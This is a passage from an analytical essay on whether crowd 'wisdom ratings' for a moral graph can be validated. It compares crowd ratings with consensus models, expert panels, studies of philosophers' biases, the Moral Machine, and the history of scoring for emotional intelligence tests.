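Multiplying the two products that include Ann, dividing by the one that doesn't, and taking the square root gives her competence, 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for Ben and 0.2 for Cal. Allowing for lucky guesses, Ann is right 95% of the time, Ben 90% and Cal 60%. If Ann says yes and the other two say no, the evidence favours yes by 19 to 13.5, so Ann's answer goes into the key even though the majority disagreed.

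The calculation does not take into account whether the answers are true. Suppose gentlemen in 1800 were asked a hundred questions about duelling, such as whether a given insult demands a challenge, or when a man may decline one. Those who knew the customs well would agree closely, so they would receive high competence scores. The resulting answer key would accurately record the code of honour, but it would not show whether fighting duels was wise.

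With this method, a shared error can also look like competence. If most people assume that each state's largest city is its capital, they will agree with one another on every state. The method would rate them highly and put their answers in the key, including the wrong ones. McCoy and Prelec's main criticism of consensus models is that these models are still designed to find the consensus answer, however they weight people's votes.

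In practice, researchers can easily start treating the consensus as the correct answer. Ortega, Chen and Whitney (2023), in *Inferential Emotion Tracking reveals impaired context-based emotion processing*, had 102 people watch film clips and rate the feelings of a character whom they had blurred out. They used a consensus model to calculate the "correct" ratings, which they called a proxy for ground truth. Some tests of emotional intelligence also use consensus this way. They then scored each viewer's accuracy by how well the viewer's ratings matched the proxy. Viewers with more autistic traits scored lower on one of the two scales, which measured how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling was. The researchers took this as a sign that such people may have trouble reading emotional context. On their own, the scores show only that these viewers saw the clips differently from the rest. The majority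 is probably right about the character if film-makers arranged the scene so that most viewers would understand it, but that reason comes from outside the ratings.

### Adding a forecast to the moral graph

Asking the moral graph's raters to forecast how many others will say yes would take little effort, and the forecasts would be useful even without the surprisingly popular rule. The forty raters who approved of sitting with a grieving friend all expected to be in the minority, so they were not echoing what they took to be the general view. We couldn't learn that from their wisdom ratings alone. They may still have been echoing their own friends, or the story may have persuaded them. If a well-written story sways raters more than they expect it to sway others, "yes" will be surprisingly popular for that reason alone.

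The graph would also need more raters for each arrow. With about fifteen judgments per arrow, the 40% in the example would be six yes votes. If two of those six raters had voted no and made the same forecasts as the other no voters, the actual share of yes votes and the mean forecast would both be 27%, and the rule would not favor either answer.

Consensus analysis would need a different design, because the trial's three stories per participant are too few to estimate anyone's competence. If a few hundred people each judged the same forty stories, researchers could see whether one standard of wisdom explains most of the agreement or whether two groups are each applying their own. They would then know whose standard a rating reflects, and would not mistake an average of two opposed standards for a single mild opinion.

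A surprisingly popular minority answer is a good reason to look more closely at a value. But the answers alone can't show which raters have learned something from grief and which have been hiding a prejudice. To find out, researchers would have to learn more about the forty people, starting with what they have lived through.

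## Do experts and practitioners agree with the crowd?

One way to check whether a minority of raters knows something is to have a panel of experts and practitioners judge the same transitions as the crowd. If the panel sided with the wisdom ratings on the discriminating pairs, popularity would be a poor explanation of those ratings. Nobody seems to have asked such a panel to judge the transitions in a moral graph. The abortion test, with "Informed Autonomy" as the expert value, drew its experts from the raters themselves. But researchers have studied how much ethicists agree, what influences their judgments and how lay people rate them, and the results suggest how far to trust a panel's verdict.

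### Who could sit on the panel

Moral philosophers are the obvious experts to compare with the crowd. In *Moral Experts* (1972), Peter Singer argued against the view, then common among philosophers, that they know no better than anyone else what people ought to do. He argued that working out what to do means gathering facts, deciding which of them matter, and guarding against one's own bias. He also argued that philosophers have practice in spotting bad arguments, understand moral concepts well, and can think about moral questions full-time. Singer thought it would be surprising if they did not reach sound conclusions more often than others.

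The advantages matter most when a question depends on argument. But whether curiosity serves a tired ten-year-old better than discipline depends heavily on what children are like, and a teacher may know more about that than a Kant scholar.

Clinical ethicists have some of a philosopher's training and a practitioner's experience. Hospitals ask them for advice when, say, a patient refuses treatment that would save her life. The ethicists meet the families and see some of what happens afterward. But they work within the law and hospital policy, so their advice may partly reflect what a hospital can defend.

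In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that to decide which of two kinds of pleasure is better, we should go by the preference of people who know both, or of the majority of them if they disagree. Philosophers call these people *competent judges*. Klingefjord and colleagues' definition of wisdom also depends on people who have lived by both values, such as someone who used to cheer up grieving friends and now sits with them in their grief.

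People who have tried two values have usually lived by one and then the other, so they judge both from the standpoint of the later one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers find 40 people who have tried both Full Options and Own Words as ways of helping a friend with a hard decision. Thirty moved from Full Options to Own Words, and ten moved the other way. If everyone prefers the value they moved to, 75% of these judges will favour Own Words. That figure would only reflect the direction people moved, and they could have moved because of fashion as well as insight.

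People who tried the new value and went back to their old one would be more informative. Mill argued that people who give up what he called the higher pleasures for lower ones have first lost the capacity to enjoy the higher. He may have been right about some of them, but researchers who reasoned the same way would dismiss the people most likely to disagree.

### Picking out the experts

Sarah McGrath raised the main objection to moral experts in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise* (2008). We can trust a weather forecaster without knowing any meteorology, because we can see whether it rains. We have no such independent check on a person's moral judgments. To decide whether someone is usually right about morality, we have to use our own moral views, and on a disputed question those are the views we wanted help with.

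Soprano (2023), in *In Crowd Veritas*, collected thousands of judgments from ordinary people on whether public statements were true, and found that they often agreed with those of expert fact-checkers. This agreement is good evidence for the crowd because the experts' verdicts rest on records that anyone can look up, and there are no such records for judgments of moral wisdom.

McGrath's objection is about whether we can recognise moral experts, so it applies even if Singer is right that they exist. A panel is a weak criterion for checking crowd ratings if nobody can confirm its expertise.

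One reply is to test candidates on easy cases, which can rule out a few bad judges but can't show that the rest are better than the crowd at hard cases. For example, we don't need a track record to know that anyone who thinks it is fine to torture animals for fun is no moral expert. But nearly everyone in the crowd would pass that test too.

Even without an answer key, we can check some parts of a moral judgment. Advice to a dying patient's family rests on beliefs about what dying patients usually want, and those beliefs can be wrong. We can also see whether a person judges similar cases the same way, and whether the order of the questions changes their answers. Some advice includes a forecast, such as that a friend will be glad to have heard the truth, and a practitioner could build up a track record on such forecasts. Failing these checks casts doubt on a person's expertise, but someone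 who passes may still have poor values.

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman lists five things a layperson can use to choose between two experts who disagree: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts take each side, what third parties think of the two (including their credentials), any interests or biases, and their past records. He thought past records might be the best guide, because a layperson who can't predict an eclipse can still see whether a predicted one happens. McGrath's objection therefore removes what may be the most useful item on the list, at least where the moral question can't be turned into a forecast.

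The other four are of some use. A layperson who can't judge an expert's premises can still notice who answers objections and who avoids them, though a fluent speaker may look better than a careful one. Goldman warned that head counts mean little if the experts on one side are all followers of the same teacher, because their errors aren't independent. Credentials show that other philosophers respect a philosopher, so relying on them means trusting those philosophers' judgment. Interests are the easiest to check, since a researcher can find out each panel member's employer and church and choose a panel whose biases at least differ.

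### How far experts agree with one another

Experts who disagree with one another can't, as a group, agree very closely with a crowd. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the largest survey of philosophers' opinions, which in 2020 invited 7,685 philosophers to answer up to 100 questions. The 1,785 who finished it (23%) were divided on some of the best-known questions in ethics.

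Two of these questions are about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In the standard version, someone can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into its path. The last column gives the chance that two randomly chosen philosophers would agree, calculated from the survey's counts after excluding anyone who answered "other". Two people who picked answers at random would agree half the time on each trolley question and a third of the time on eating animals.

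| Question | Most common answer | Other answers | Chance that two agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the trolley? | Yes, 63.4% | No, 13.3% | 71% |
| Push the man? | No, 56.0% | Yes, 22.0% | 60% |
| Eat animals and animal products? | Both permissible, 48.0% | Vegetarian, 26.5%; vegan, 18.4% | 39% |

They also divided on the underlying theories. Virtue ethics, which starts from good character, drew 37.0%. Deontology, which starts from duties, drew 32.1%, and consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, drew 30.6%. Respondents could choose more than one theory. Specialists in normative ethics, the study of what makes acts right or wrong, were nearly as divided over eating meat. About 49% leaned towards vegetarianism or veganism, compared with 45% of all respondents.

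Bourget and Chalmers think it is unclear whether philosophers' views tend to converge on the truth, so they do not offer these figures as a guide to it. Among the respondents, 26.1% also leaned towards moral anti-realism, roughly the view that there are no moral facts to discover. A panel would therefore probably include a few people who doubt that there is anything for it to measure.

The survey may overstate how much philosophers would disagree about everyday values. It used well-known philosophical questions so that most respondents would recognise them, and a question usually becomes well known in philosophy because people dispute it. Philosophers who disagree about the footbridge dilemma might readily agree that sitting with a grieving friend is better than trying to cheer him up, but nobody seems to have surveyed them on questions like that.

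Clinical ethicists work on real cases, but they disagree too. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) discusses MedEthEx, an early program for giving ethical advice to doctors. A medical ethicist trained it by scoring the possible responses to a case on four duties: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just. She then marked one response as right. The program needed a single answer for each case, so it couldn't learn from two trainers who disagreed. It could only predict what one ethicist would say, although ethicists differ about cases, principles and whole frameworks. A panel with one member also reflects only one person's judgment, and its verdicts may look consistent because nobody else was there to disagree.

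Experts seem to agree more about the quality of moral reasoning than about its conclusions. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of how language models reason about moral dilemmas, recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy. They wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, such as considerations that a good answer should mention, and weighted each from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). For 100 of the scenarios, two experts independently judged whether answers from three language models met the criteria. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each judge said yes half the time, 0.75 would mean that they agreed on about 88% of the items.

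That is high agreement, but it is about whether an answer meets a criterion somebody else has written. We learn little from it about whether the raters would have written the same criteria, and a reviewer had already revised each set before the rating began.

The same study also tested whether its scoring favoured particular verdicts. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote high-quality arguments for a randomly assigned conclusion, and a second group wrote high-quality arguments for the opposite one. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers wanted this result because they had designed the criteria not to favour either conclusion. But it also means the scores don't show which value experts consider wiser, which is what we would need to check a crowd rating that favours one value over another.

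### What training does not prevent

Singer expected a philosopher's training to guard against bias. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested whether the order in which people read cases affects their judgments, a bias that nobody defends. They gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral scenarios and varied the order between participants. The scenarios included trolley problems, cases of moral luck (a drunk driver who happens to kill someone and one who doesn't) and cases contrasting harm done with harm allowed.

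The order of the cases shifted philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's. People who read the footbridge case first were more likely to judge it and the side-track case alike. The order also affected how many philosophers afterward said they accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested expertise under more favourable conditions. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, including 104 professors specialising in ethics, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait fifteen seconds before each answer.

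The researchers also tested whether wording affects people's choices. In the scenario, a disease threatens to kill 800 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Some participants read instead that 600 would die under the first programme, which is the same outcome. People generally prefer the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

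Order and wording both substantially affected the philosophers' answers, no less than they affected the comparison group's. The delay did not reduce these effects, and they were no smaller among philosophers who knew the problems, said they already had a stable opinion, or claimed expertise on these issues.

Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out that answering such findings by appeal to expertise works only if philosophers' intuitions are both different from lay people's and better. In their experiment, casting participants as the actor rather than an observer changed philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's, but in the opposite direction. So philosophers' intuitions differed in that respect but were no better.

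These experiments do not show that philosophers are poor judges of value. The scenarios were artificial, and a nudge has the most effect on close calls. Other studies that Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite found that philosophers did better than comparison groups on simple maths problems with a tempting wrong answer, and that philosophy graduate students were better at weighing arguments and evidence. But a panel is a risky check on the crowd if the same irrelevant features influence both. If GPT-4's story about the move from discipline to curiosity sways both, they will agree because of the story.

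Researchers could reduce the risk by giving the panel the two values cards without a story and reversing their order for half the members. To measure how much wording affects the panel on the actual task, they could also write some cards in two versions that mean the same thing and see how often a panellist's verdict changes.

### Should a car spare the young?

The Moral Machine, an online game, let visitors decide whom a driverless car should spare when it cannot avoid killing someone. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025), which compares chatbots with the human players, reports the players' preference for the young as 0.5, meaning that being young rather than old raised a character's chance of being spared by 50 percentage points. In a straight choice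 between the two, players would spare the young about 75% of the time.

A year before those results came out, an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry, including lawyers, philosophers and engineers, had ruled out the preference. It held that a car's software must not distinguish between people by personal features, including age, in an unavoidable accident. The commission's and the players' views were compatible on other points. The commission put human life above that of animals, and the players also favoured humans over pets, by 0.6. The commission accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries could be justified, and the players wanted to save more lives.

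The crowd and the panel agree on points that hardly anyone disputes, so counting those points could overstate how much the two agree. Age is the more useful case because the crowd's preference differed from the panel's considered rule.

This does not prove the crowd wrong. The players judged single crashes, while the commission was deciding what manufacturers may program into every car on German roads. Someone can find a child's death sadder than an adult's and still not want the state to let machines rank citizens by age. The commission's lawyers also worked under a constitution that gives everyone equal dignity, so their verdict partly reflects one country's legal tradition.

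The game also recorded what people would choose, which is closer to prevalence than to a wisdom rating. To test a wisdom rating, researchers would have to describe someone who wanted cars to spare the young but came to believe that age should not count, and ask players whether that person became wiser. If most players said yes while still choosing to spare the young themselves, this would be a discriminating pair, and the commission would agree with the wisdom rating but not with prevalence. If they said no, the commission would disagree with both.

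### When lay people grade the ethicists

Several recent studies instead ask lay people to assess experts. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) collected answers to twelve everyday moral scenarios from language models, lay people and professional philosophers. They wrote the scenarios to mix morally important details with irrelevant ones. Then 586 people recruited online compared pairs of answers, without being told who had written them, on five questions, including which answer best picked out what mattered and which reached the clearest moral conclusion.

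The philosophers did no better than the lay writers on any of the five questions, although the researchers had predicted they would. Their best result, on reaching clear conclusions, corresponds to about a 52% probability of beating a lay answer, a difference from 50% that could be due to chance.

Perhaps philosophers are no better at this task, or perhaps they were better and the assessors couldn't tell. We can't tell which from the assessors' verdicts alone. The study used answers from only nine philosophers, and the researchers chose the best available answer to each scenario from each group, so a good lay answer competed with a good philosopher's. On average, 73% of assessors sided with the majority on each comparison, but each comparison had only about eight assessors. Eight people choosing at random between the two answers would produce an average majority of 64%.

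Lay people's ratings of philosophers' answers can't validate the crowd, because they rely on the very judgment that needs testing. If lay people had rated the philosophers higher, we would have learned that lay people admire philosophers' answers, but we would still need another reason to think those answers wise.

Style can also distort the ratings. In one earlier experiment, people rated GPT-4's answers to moral questions above those of undergraduates. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues in reply that the language of the answers produced this preference. Kilov and colleagues accept that style may have influenced their own assessors, and suggest that a model could rewrite all the answers in one style.

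Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, come closer to comparing a panel with a crowd, because they gave both the same task. They took twenty dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in the *New York Times*, and compared his advice with GPT-4's. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a style example, and the judges did not know who had written what. The judges were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students and a panel of 17 academics and clergy. All three groups rated GPT-4's advice more useful by a small majority.

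| Group | Chose GPT-4's advice |
|---|---|
| People recruited online | 59.6% |
| Business students | 51.3% |
| Academics and clergy | 55.5% |

The crowd and the experts seem to agree here, but there were too few experts to be sure. Eleven of the seventeen made these choices, and the margin of error on their figure runs from about 34% to 75%, so they could have preferred Appiah two to one. Agreement in the totals could also hide disagreement about which of GPT-4's answers were good. Asking whether an answer is useful is also different from asking whether it is wise, since a clear plan for a bad end can be useful.

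In a second experiment with 642 lay people, Meincke and colleagues varied whether the judges knew the source of the advice. The texts were the same, but judges chose GPT-4's advice 46.8% of the time when the source was named and 53.7% of the time when it was hidden, so the source's reputation moved the ratings by about seven points. The researchers add that their judges were rating the substance of the advice and the quality of the writing together, which applies to the experts too.

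Comparing lay and expert texts by computer does not reliably show whether the writers agree. Du, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Complicated Ethical Dilemma Analyzers?*, scored four lay people's answers to research-ethics cases by their similarity to published expert opinions, using measures of shared wording and meaning. But an answer that a student deserves authorship and an answer that she doesn't can share almost every word, so a panel study has to compare verdicts.

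### How much agreement to expect

If a panel and a crowd rated the same transitions, researchers would probably report the correlation between their ratings. A correlation is 0 when the two sets of ratings are unrelated, 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. A modest correlation is easy to misread because noise in either set lowers it.

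Suppose the crowd's ratings have a reliability of 0.8 and the panel's have a reliability of 0.5. A second crowd's ratings would then correlate 0.8 with the first crowd's, while a second panel of the same size would correlate only 0.5 with the first panel. Even if the crowd and panel were tracking exactly the same thing, the highest correlation to expect between them would be √(0.8 × 0.5), or 0.63, because the noise in one is unrelated to the noise in the other. An observed correlation of 0.50 would be about 79% of this ceiling. Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling is called the correction for unreliability, which the psychologist Charles Spearman introduced in 1904.

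The correction can mislead because it assumes that the crowd's errors are independent of the panel's. If both groups read the same persuasive story, its influence raises the observed correlation, and the division then enlarges that error. A correlation of 0.60 would become 0.95, which looks like near-perfect agreement about wisdom but might largely reflect the story's influence on both groups.

A larger panel is a safer remedy than a formula. If panellists differ only through noise, doubling the panel raises its reliability from 0.5 to 0.67. Quadrupling the panel raises its reliability to 0.8 and the ceiling from 0.63 to 0.80. But the philosophers in the 2020 survey disagreed partly because they hold different theories. Adding more of them would make the average more stable but would not make it correct, and the average would depend on how many philosophers from each school the researchers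 invited.

Popularity can also inflate the correlation, since it may influence both sides. Suppose the crowd's ratings correlate 0.60 with the panel's, and that prevalence (measured for each transition as the share who hold the new value minus the share who hold the old one) correlates 0.7 with the crowd and 0.6 with the panel. If prevalence were the only thing connecting them, the crowd and the panel would still correlate at 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. The *partial correlation* is what remains of their agreement once prevalence is held constant:

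(0.60 − 0.42) / √((1 − 0.7²) × (1 − 0.6²)) = 0.18 / 0.57 = 0.32

So about half of the apparent agreement disappears. With 100 transitions, the number of arrows in the 2024 trial, the margin of error on the 0.32 would run from about 0.13 to 0.48. The researchers could say that the crowd and the panel agree more than prevalence alone would explain, but not how much more.

Even 0.32 could be too high, because the calculation treats prevalence as if it had been measured exactly, and the trial had only about six participants per value. Controlling for a noisy measure of popularity doesn't fully remove popularity from the result. If the prevalence figures had a reliability of 0.8, their true correlations with the crowd and the panel would be 0.78 and 0.67, and the partial correlation would fall to 0.16.

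It could also be too low. Some values are common because many people have found them to be good, so holding prevalence constant removes some of the wisdom along with the popularity. No formula can show how much of each was removed, so the discriminating pairs still need a separate look.

The partial correlation also removes only influences that researchers have measured. A crowd of Americans and a panel of American ethicists grew up with many of the same stories about freedom and success, and both may have learned from them to admire a value that few in either group live by. The obvious next check is to ask people who grew up elsewhere.

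## What happened when emotional intelligence tests were scored by consensus?

Research on *emotional intelligence*, the ability to recognise, understand and manage feelings, has already compared a crowd with a panel of experts when neither had an answer key. Psychologists who test this ability must decide what counts as the right answer to a question such as how angry a face looks. The developers of the best-known test have revised their way of deciding this over about 25 years, and other researchers have checked how their methods affected the scores.

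The Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) has 141 questions. They ask, for example, how much happiness a photographed face expresses, which feelings combine to make another, and how well a given action would manage someone's mood. Most questions use a five-point scale.

### Three ways to mark an answer

In *consensus scoring*, an answer's score is the share of the public who chose it. In an example from Wilhelm (2005), in *Measures of Emotional Intelligence*, people rate the happiness in a photograph on five levels, and 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of them choose each level, from lowest to highest. Picking the middle level scores 0.40, and picking the highest scores 0.10. *Expert scoring* works the same way, except that the shares come from a group of emotion researchers.

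The developers adopted a third rule, called *veridical* (truthful) scoring, for the test's new edition. Mayer, Caruso and colleagues (2025) describe the rule in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*. Specialists consult the research on emotion, discuss each question, and agree on which answers deserve full, partial or no credit.

If a posed smile in a photograph fools most viewers, the public's answers and those of 21 experts might earn the following credit.

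| Happiness in the face (invented figures) | Consensus credit | Expert credit | Veridical credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.52 | Full |
| Slight | 0.15 | 0.29 | Partial |
| Moderate | 0.25 | 0.10 | None |
| Strong | 0.40 | 0.10 | None |
| Extreme | 0.15 | 0.00 | None |

A viewer who sees through the smile earns the least credit under consensus scoring and the most under the other two rules. Consensus scoring always gives the most credit to the most common answer, so it can't count that answer as wrong on any question.

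A wisdom rating is also a consensus score, although the moral graph method uses it to rank values instead of people.

The case for consensus scoring is better than the smile example suggests. Wilhelm reports the usual rationale, that many important areas of human ability have no accepted standard of correctness. For some questions, common opinion also determines the right answer. A word means what most speakers use it to mean, so a vocabulary test could reasonably base its answer key on a survey of speakers. Mayer, Salovey and colleagues argue in *Emotional Intelligence as a Standard Intelligence* (2001) that feelings are somewhat like this. They say that people have evolved to express emotions in similar ways, and that knowing how most people would react to an event is part of knowing what a feeling means.

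### When the two keys disagreed

For the Multi-Factor Emotional Intelligence Scale (1999), the predecessor of the MSCEIT, two of the test's authors served as the experts. Roberts, Zeidner and Matthews (2001) gave that test to a new sample and scored the answers by both consensus and expert judgment. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.48 overall. For the part on recognising emotions, the correlation was 0.02, so a person's score by one method barely predicted their score by the other. For the other three parts, the correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.78. The researchers also reduced each set of scores to a single general factor, which represents what the parts of the test have in common, and the two factors correlated at only 0.26.

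They concluded that at least one of the rules should be dropped. They also suspected that a test with a consensus key measures conformity, since it would mark down a writer or artist who finds an original way to express a feeling.

Mayer and colleagues replied in 2001 that two authors answering a long test were not an ideal panel. For the MSCEIT, they had 21 members of the International Society for Research on Emotion answer the questions. When they scored more than 2,000 people against these experts' answers and against the consensus, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.98. On conformity, they argued that finding the answer others also find, which most intelligence tests require, is different from being unable to think beyond it. A composer, for example, needs to know how listeners will react to a melody before she can do anything new with it.

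This answers the point about artists, because a composer's originality depends on predicting her listeners correctly. It doesn't answer the worry about a crowd that is wrong. A man who thought duelling foolish in 1800 could have correctly predicted what other gentlemen would say, but a consensus key would still have marked his own opinion wrong.

In their rejoinder, *Slow Down, You Move Too Fast* (2001), the critics acknowledged that the two rules now agreed better. They still thought the scoring was problematic, partly because it neglects differences between groups in what counts as normal behaviour.

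The rise from 0.48 to 0.98 has at least two possible causes. The developers replaced two experts with 21, and the answers of two experts are so noisy that a larger panel's should agree better with any other set of answers. They also replaced the questions. Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues (2014), in *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?*, suspect that the developers made the two keys agree by modifying the test, perhaps at the expense of its quality. Dropping the questions on which experts and the public differ would raise agreement even if neither group had become better at judging emotions. Asking the 21 experts to answer the 1999 questions would have shown how much of the rise came from the larger panel.

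### Inside a correlation of 0.99

Fiori and colleagues gave the MSCEIT to 729 French-speaking Belgians, all psychology students or their acquaintances. They scored the answers by both rules, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 to 0.99 across the test's eight subtests and four branches.

In their 2025 article, the test's developers recall recommending the experts' key, but Fiori and colleagues report that the developers had always preferred the public's. Because the two keys gave such similar scores, the choice would hardly have changed anyone's result.

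Agreement varied more on individual questions. The two sets of marks correlated above 0.90 on 97 of the 141 questions. On 12, they were unrelated or ran in opposite directions, because experts and the public had chosen different answers. The other 32 fell in between. The 12 questions make up only about 9% of the test, too few to affect the total much, so comparing only totals would miss the questions where it matters whether experts or the public set the marks.

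Fiori and colleagues then used item response theory, which estimates how able each person is and how hard each question is from the same set of answers. On a good question, abler people are more likely to pick the best answer. For several questions, the answer experts had marked as best was not associated with the highest ability.

This is weaker evidence against the experts than it sounds. The researchers had no separate measure of ability, so the people they counted as "most able" were those whose answers on the whole test came closest to the experts'. The finding shows that some questions don't fit the rest of the test, either because the experts were wrong about them or because those questions measure something else.

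The models also showed that the test was most precise for people more than one standard deviation below average, roughly the lowest sixth. People with average and high scores mostly gave the same answers, so differences between their scores meant little. On 43 of the 50 questions about emotions in faces and pictures, the most common answer was that the named emotion was absent, so people often scored well by not reporting the emotion.

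Part of the cause is probably the answer key. A question that only the most perceptive people answer correctly would separate them from everyone else, but consensus scoring rules such questions out. An expert key that nearly matches the public's also excludes most of them. Haag, Bellinghausen and Jilinskaya-Pandey (2021), in *QEPro*, accept that consensus can help identify wrong answers, but doubt that it can separate people on the finer questions of social life.

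The moral graph ranks values, not people, so the finding doesn't transfer directly, but crowd ratings could have a similar weakness. Raters may reliably reject cruelty or self-deception but not reliably tell which of two decent values is wiser. The graph's designers care most about the top of the ranking, which is where the emotional intelligence test worked worst.

### Two readings of near-perfect agreement

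A correlation of 0.99 could mean that the crowd is as good as the experts. If most adults know a lot about feelings, their individual mistakes should largely cancel out in a big enough group, leaving an average close to what specialists know. Earlier work by Peter Legree, which Mayer and colleagues cite, supports this reading. He found single experts unreliable, and his results indicated that a pool of experts would move towards the general consensus. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT V2.0* (2003), by the test's developers, also supports it. The paper reports that 21 experts endorsed many of the same answers as 2,112 members of the public but agreed more with one another, particularly where research gives clearer answers, as with faces. We would expect this if both groups tended towards the same correct answers and the experts did so more consistently.

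The same correlation could mean that the experts share the crowd's conventions. Mayer and colleagues explain the agreement by proposing that experts on emotion find the correct answer "by paying attention to the consensual information of the group". They don't regard this as a fault, because they think emotional meaning depends partly on consensus. But it implies that the experts' errors are not independent of the public's, so both scoring keys could contain the same mistake.

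The agreement doesn't even show that the 21 were experts. If 40% of the public choose an answer, the share choosing it among 21 people picked at random would fall between about 29% and 51% roughly two times in three. Over 141 questions these differences would largely cancel out, so a key made from 21 random people would also give scores close to the public's. The experts' closer agreement with one another is stronger evidence of expertise, although people who have read the same textbooks might agree more closely for that reason.

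The two readings lead to different predictions about questions where research contradicts common belief. Mayer and colleagues give the example of asking why Billy beat up Bobby. Most people would probably say that Billy was unhappy with himself, but more recent evidence suggests that bullies tend to have high self-esteem. If experts give the research answer and the public doesn't, the crowd is not as good as the experts on that question, even if the two groups agree closely on others.

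The two sides disagree about fake smiles. Fiori and colleagues, citing earlier work, hold that only a small group of specialists can spot them and that the answer key should follow this minority. Mayer and colleagues think the public can probably spot them too, but less reliably. Researchers could settle this by filming people who are amused and people who are pretending, then asking viewers which is which. The test's developers once used a similar method called target scoring, in which the person in the photograph reported what they had felt. They abandoned it because it suits only some questions and because some people have unusual reactions.

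### Eight specialists and a manual

In 2012, the MSCEIT's developers still defended its original scoring methods in *The validity of the MSCEIT*. Other researchers had begun to write tests that use an established theory of emotion to set the correct answers in advance. Haag and colleagues, for instance, wrote one for French-speaking managers. The developers objected to relying on a single theory because not everyone will accept it, and because even good theories fit the evidence imperfectly, so some correct answers would lose marks.

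For the 2025 edition, the developers recruited a panel of eight psychologists who had published on emotion, four women and four men, from universities in North America, Europe, Asia and Australia. The developers wrote 159 new questions from the research literature and gave the panel a manual of 12 to 22 pages on each of the test's four areas. The panel used the manuals to grade every answer option, then discussed the questions they disagreed on. Four of them also met in person. After a pilot study with 523 people, the developers sent eight doubtful questions back to the panel, which discarded six.

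The published test has only 83 scored questions, but most of the later cuts had other reasons. The developers removed questions that did not fit the rest of the test, were too easy, made a section too long, or worked differently for different groups of people. They also changed some marks for statistical reasons. The video questions proved too easy, so the developers withdrew the partial credit that the specialists had awarded for some answers, although the need for harder questions doesn't make those answers wrong.

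The new edition is still more precise for low scorers. On a scale where 100 is average, the margin of error is about 15 points for a score of 130 and about 9 points for a score of 85. In a separate group of 221 people who took both editions, the scores correlated at 0.69 after corrections for unreliability and for the group's narrow range of scores, so the two editions would rank people rather differently. We can't attribute this to the new scoring, because the developers also replaced almost all the questions and changed most of the answer formats. They could measure the effect of the scoring by applying all three rules to the same set of answers.

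The test's original developers and staff of the company that publishes it helped write the 2025 article. Veridical scoring has a better rationale than the old rules, but none of the article's five studies compares the new scores with how people behave, so they don't show that it identifies people who handle feelings better.

### What carries over to moral questions

Fiori and colleagues advise test developers to choose questions on which experts and the public disagree somewhat. Researchers who compare a panel with the moral graph's raters could do the same by including discriminating pairs and keeping them even if they lower the overall agreement. Removing those pairs would raise the correlation without making either group wiser.

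The manuals could also help, at least with the factual part of a moral question, such as what motivates a tired ten-year-old. A panel that had read a summary of the research would make fewer factual mistakes than one relying on memory, and its errors would be more independent of the crowd's.

But nobody could write such a manual for the rest of the question. Research can show how people later feel about an abortion, but no findings establish how much weight to give the life of the fetus. In 2001 Mayer and colleagues blamed part of the trouble with emotions on a shortage of authoritative textbooks and school courses, and expected experts to differ more clearly from the public once these existed. Ethics has had textbooks for centuries, yet philosophers are still split almost evenly among three families of theory. A manual based on one of these would have the same defect as an emotion test scored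 by a single theory, because people who reject the theory would have no reason to accept the scores.

Discarding questions without clear answers would do more damage in ethics. The emotion panel could drop six of 159 questions and still have a test of emotional intelligence, because no particular question mattered much. But contested moral questions are the ones people want guidance on, and abortion would be among the first dropped.

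The discarded questions could also include most of the discriminating pairs. Suppose a panel judges 100 pairs of values, 10 of them discriminating. It discards 20 pairs it can't agree on, including 9 of the discriminating ones. If the crowd's wisdom ratings match the panel on all of the remaining 80, the researchers can report perfect agreement. But prevalence would also match the panel on 79 of those 80.

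A moral panel would do better to keep the disputed pairs and publish its members' votes and reasons. Each member should also record a verdict before the discussion. If eight people agree only after talking, they may have found the better answer together, or seven may have given way to the most confident.

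## Does agreement across cultures show that a rating is wise?

The moral graph trial sampled only Americans, who may agree with American ethicists simply because both grew up with the same stories. Raters from other countries could help test this. Suppose people in Peru, Japan and Morocco all judge that someone became wiser by learning to sit with a grieving friend instead of trying to cheer him up. If local fashion explained these judgments, the same fashion must have arisen in three places with different religions, family customs and schools. An ability to recognise wisdom, if people have one, would be a single explanation for all three.

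Witnesses who drove home together may all be repeating one person's mistake, so their matching accounts are less convincing than those of witnesses who never met. People in different countries have been trading with, conquering and converting one another for centuries, so their agreement may also come from a single source.

### Galton's problem

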